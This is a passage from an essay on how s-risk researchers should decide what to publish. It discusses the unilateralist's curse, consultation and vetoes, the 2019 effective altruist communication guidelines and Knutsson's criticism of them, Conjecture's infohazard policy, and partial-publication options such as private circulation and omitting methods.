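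The remaining approach is for researchers to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because tall people aren't especially optimistic. A majority vote is better. In the example with five researchers, at least three would have to be wrong, so the chance of harmful publication falls from 41 percent to about 0.9 percent (again assuming independent mistakes). If a vote isn't practical, a researcher can imagine how one would go.

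Scientists have occasionally managed something like this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the pause until February 1975, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar.

If researchers defer to one another, the most cautious person may end up deciding for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and their examples include the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. Suppose that publishing a text would be beneficial, and each of twenty researchers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any one of them can block it, there is an 88 percent chance that it won't be published. A majority vote protects against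 both wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding, so the objection applies to vetoes, not to all consultation. But informal consultation can easily turn into a veto, because few people want to publish something after a colleague has called it dangerous.

It also matters who votes. The paper points out that people who think an initiative is bad may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can is biased towards going ahead. For example, someone who decided years ago that s-risk research was too dangerous to enter wouldn't be asked to vote. But it also seems unfair to give a vote to someone who intends to publish whatever the result.

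A more serious objection is that imagining a vote would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws on this concession.

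They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a wider group that included the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. They also suggest that scholars used to be far too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right level of deference. Modern science rewards originality, so this justification is weaker today.

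The Ellsberg case also differs from most s-risk cases because he told the public something that powerful people already knew and were hiding, while an essay with a new idea for causing or threatening suffering would inform powerful people too. The comparison works better for an essay warning that a particular institution is easy for a malevolent person to take over, because its leaders might want to suppress the warning to avoid embarrassment.

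### A dispute about consulting first

One commenter on the forum post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* thought its arguments had merit but weren't new. The commenter was unsure whether more open discussion would help or harm, and recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution. The commenter was more bothered that someone had publicly argued for treating a possible hazard more casually, under an attention-grabbing title, which seemed "likely quite unilateralist".

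The commenter proposed that someone who doubts that a topic is dangerous should first discuss those doubts privately and thoroughly with people who are more worried. If they still disagree, the doubter should find out how opinions are distributed and consider whether this is a case of the unilateralist's curse. The commenter suggested taking the post down until this had happened, because it is much easier to hold back a text than to withdraw it later, and cautious people tend to stay out of public arguments about hazards.

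The author replied that private conversations had already failed to produce a convincing counterargument, but this covers only half of the procedure. Talking to worried people is a good way to find a mistake, but the curse affects people who have heard every argument and remain convinced. The author would also need to know how many of those people thought the post should appear. Publishing it was reasonable if most of them did, even if a few strongly objected, but otherwise their failure to change the author's mind isn't much of a defence.

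The procedure doesn't specify how many people to consult or when to stop, and a newcomer may not know anyone who is more worried. It also puts a greater burden on people who favour openness than on people who favour silence. Someone who quietly decides not to publish a useful warning never has to justify that decision, although the paper's reasoning applies to it too if others were relying on them to speak. If the post's arguments really weren't new, repeating them probably did little harm, and a full round of consultation may have been unnecessary.

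### The 2019 guidelines and their critic

The best-documented attempt to coordinate what s-risk researchers write is a set of guidelines that Vollmer and colleagues wrote for the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute, which preceded the Center on Long-Term Risk. They worried about people who combine three beliefs: that the future will contain more bad than good, that one should act on one's own calculation even if almost everyone disagrees, and that one should take one's ideas literally and pursue them in unconventional ways. They didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism, and they were already arguing against acting alone, so they asked people to do less to promote pessimism about the future.

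In practice, this meant writing about ways to reduce s-risks without saying that the future could be bad overall. They suggested circulating riskier texts as private documents, and said the foundation had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way. Writers were to cite the best arguments against their own views, and to describe suffering graphically only where the main point needed it. Anyone who couldn't reconcile cooperation with honesty was to choose honesty. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications.

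*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) gave matching advice to people who mainly want to prevent extinction. Beckstead asked them to acknowledge that a surviving humanity might still have a tragic future, and to mention ways of preventing astronomical suffering where the audience might be receptive. Several organisations endorsed the guidelines, including 80,000 Hours and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead worked. Neither document was public at first, and readers of both were told to ask before sharing them.

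Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, objected strongly. A director of the Effective Altruism Foundation showed him both documents in July 2019. That month, Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. The foundation's guidelines also suggested citing Beckstead's dissertation, which argues for the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. Knutsson writes that he was essentially told he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. He raised the question of whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views, and says neither organisation answered when he asked. He adds that he doesn't have conclusive evidence for everything he describes and doesn't accuse the foundation's staff of malicious intentions.

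Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the only motive. Several people behind the guidelines had promoted forms of utilitarianism, and critics have long argued that utilitarianism could justify killing too.

His suspicion about the grant remains unproven, and the fear of violence seems reasonable whoever else benefited from the guidelines. But because the guidelines were private, outsiders could not tell whether they were a safety measure or an attempt to promote one side's moral views. The effect on debate could be much the same either way, since a researcher who needs funding has a reason to avoid the discouraged opinion. Because of such pressures, Knutsson (2020) later urged people to make an extra effort to discuss pessimism and negative utilitarianism. The foundation eventually published the guidelines and said most of the feedback it had received was positive.

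The guidelines also discouraged a moral and factual claim, which is very different from withholding a method. Whether the future will be good on balance is one of the main considerations in choosing between preventing extinction and preventing s-risks, so discouraging one answer makes it harder to choose well. It would also do almost nothing to stop a sadist, who has no use for the conclusion that the future will be bad. The advice about private documents and graphic descriptions is more relevant to him, although Vollmer and colleagues had other readers in mind.

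### What organisations keep secret

The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't appear to have published a newer policy on reviewing or withholding its own research. In December 2021 it committed itself to being "as transparent as possible" about its activities. In its review of that year, it mentioned that it had developed more considered views on "potential backfire risks from our work". It has continued to promote introductory material openly, announcing its beginner's guide and an introductory fellowship on the EA Forum in October 2023. An outsider can't tell from any of this how its staff would handle a scenario that seemed too dangerous to publish.

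Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is an older but more explicit model. Conjecture, an AI company, was concerned about information that could speed up the development of very powerful AI, so it adopted graded secrecy, which gave staff options between telling everyone and telling no one. The policy lists five kinds of information to presume hazardous, but otherwise mostly sets out a process and relies on the judgement of project leads and a coordinator.

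A process like this ensures that someone other than the author considers whether a piece is dangerous, which is needed because of the unilateralist's curse, but that person still has to judge what is dangerous. Because Conjecture published its policy, outsiders could criticise the rules without seeing the information they protected. Publishing the 2019 guidelines from the start would have caused less suspicion. S-risk organisations could easily copy Conjecture's approach, but a company can bind only its own employees, and many people who write about s-risks are independent.

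Biosecurity gives some idea of what long-term secrecy does to a field. Effective altruists who work on preventing engineered pandemics are often reluctant to discuss specific threats, and some complain about the results. Senior people disagree about what counts as hazardous. They often can't explain their judgement without revealing the hazard, so junior people defer to them instead of learning to judge for themselves. One researcher described newcomers who fixate on a handful of approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and rarely look for others.

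Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. For example, buying high-end respirators for 1 percent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each. A government would reasonably want to know what threat could justify that expense, and advisers who won't say seem to be hiding a weak argument. One broadly sympathetic professor couldn't understand how anyone expected to solve a problem without discussing what it was.

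Danger is only one reason people in biosecurity share so little. The head of one biosecurity grant programme welcomed these complaints and said the organisation behind it also held back because writing things up takes time and because it worried about public relations and relationships with donors. Once secrecy is normal, outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart. *Democratising Risk*, an essay about how effective altruists treat their critics, demands that they "stop classifying everything as info hazards".

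S-risk research is probably more vulnerable to these problems than biosecurity. It is much smaller, it has few experts outside the movement who could correct it, and its claims are already hard to test. Biosecurity researchers also have dangerous technical facts to protect, so an s-risk organisation that became equally secretive would have the same problems while protecting much less. Both fields would benefit from naming someone newcomers can ask whether an idea is safe to discuss, which is one of the remedies suggested for biosecurity.

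### Between silence and full publication

A researcher worried about a text can often change how they publish it instead of abandoning it. Different changes protect against different dangers, so it helps to know which danger the text poses.

| Option | Danger it reduces | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private circulation | Malicious people getting a new idea or a means of pressure | Fewer critics and recruits |
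| Staged release | An irreversible mistake | Delay |
| Leaving out methods | Capable readers getting instructions | Critics can't check feasibility |
| Leaving out vivid scenes | A cruel wish growing stronger | Readers may underestimate the harm |
| Writing about safeguards | Attention to the worst outcomes | It is harder to show why a safeguard matters |
| Denying perpetrators fame | Imitation and the pursuit of notoriety | Less detailed case histories |

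Private circulation reduces the most dangers, and also tends to keep a text out of AI training data. But a single recipient can leak the text. In a hypothetical case where thirty people receive a draft and each independently has a 2 percent chance of passing it on, the chance of a leak is about 45 percent. The 2019 guidelines included a request not to share them without permission, and they are now on Knutsson's website. A leaked document also attracts more interest than an ordinary one, because its readers know that somebody wanted to hide it. Private circulation therefore works best for short texts that go to a few people who can use them.

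Staged release starts in the same way but is meant to end in publication. An author might first show a draft to two people who are likely to disagree with her, then to people who could build the safeguard, and finally publish the revised version. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria spent years looking for a flaw in their argument before they went public. The risk is that she never publishes, because waiting another month always feels safe. It would help to set a date at the start for deciding whether to publish, and to agree on who takes part in the decision.

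Methods are usually the easiest thing to leave out, since safeguards against tyrants rarely depend on them. Omitting them is a bigger loss when people disagree about whether something is possible at all, because critics then need the details, but the author can share those privately. Leaving out methods doesn't help prevent extortion, because someone can make a threat without knowing how to carry it out.

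If an author leaves the worst scenario out of an essay, it would also be better not to mention the omission, because malicious readers could learn from it that such a scenario exists and that informed people fear it. A dull title helps for the same reason. Not mentioning the omission isn't dishonest as long as the author doesn't claim the essay is complete.

Specialist essays lose little by leaving out vivid scenes, because their readers already accept that extreme suffering would be terrible. Such scenes matter more in writing for the public. Vollmer and colleagues accept that graphic descriptions may be important for conveying how bad an experience is, and readers who don't grasp this may not care about preventing it. An account of something that has already happened to real people could convey it without inventing a new cruelty.

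Writing about safeguards instead of outcomes gives malicious readers less information they can use and gives worried readers something to work on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on "safe Pareto improvements", one of the two lines of research it describes in 2026, fits this approach. These are changes to how parties bargain that would leave none of them worse off. A paper on them can discuss how to make failed negotiations less destructive without describing the destruction in detail. But the respirator example shows the limits of this approach. Nobody can judge whether a safeguard is worth paying for without some idea of what it prevents, so a field that wrote only about safeguards would soon have trouble justifying them.

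Researchers can selectively apply the journalists' rule of denying perpetrators fame. An essay on malevolent leaders won't make Hitler or Stalin more famous, and leaving out their names would only make the essay harder to check. The rule makes more sense for obscure people, especially living ones, who have said that they want to cause a catastrophe. A researcher can describe such a person's motives without naming them, showing their photograph, or quoting their manifesto at length. Similarly, a scenario can work without making its imaginary villain brilliant or charismatic.

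For most s-risk essays, it is enough to leave out methods and gratuitous detail and use a calm title. A few justify private circulation, such as an essay that identifies a new way to pressure a particular institution. Ideally, that institution would see it first. Meanwhile, the author could publish the general case for refusing to give in to threats. Refusing makes potential victims less attractive targets, and the general case doesn't reveal which of them is vulnerable.
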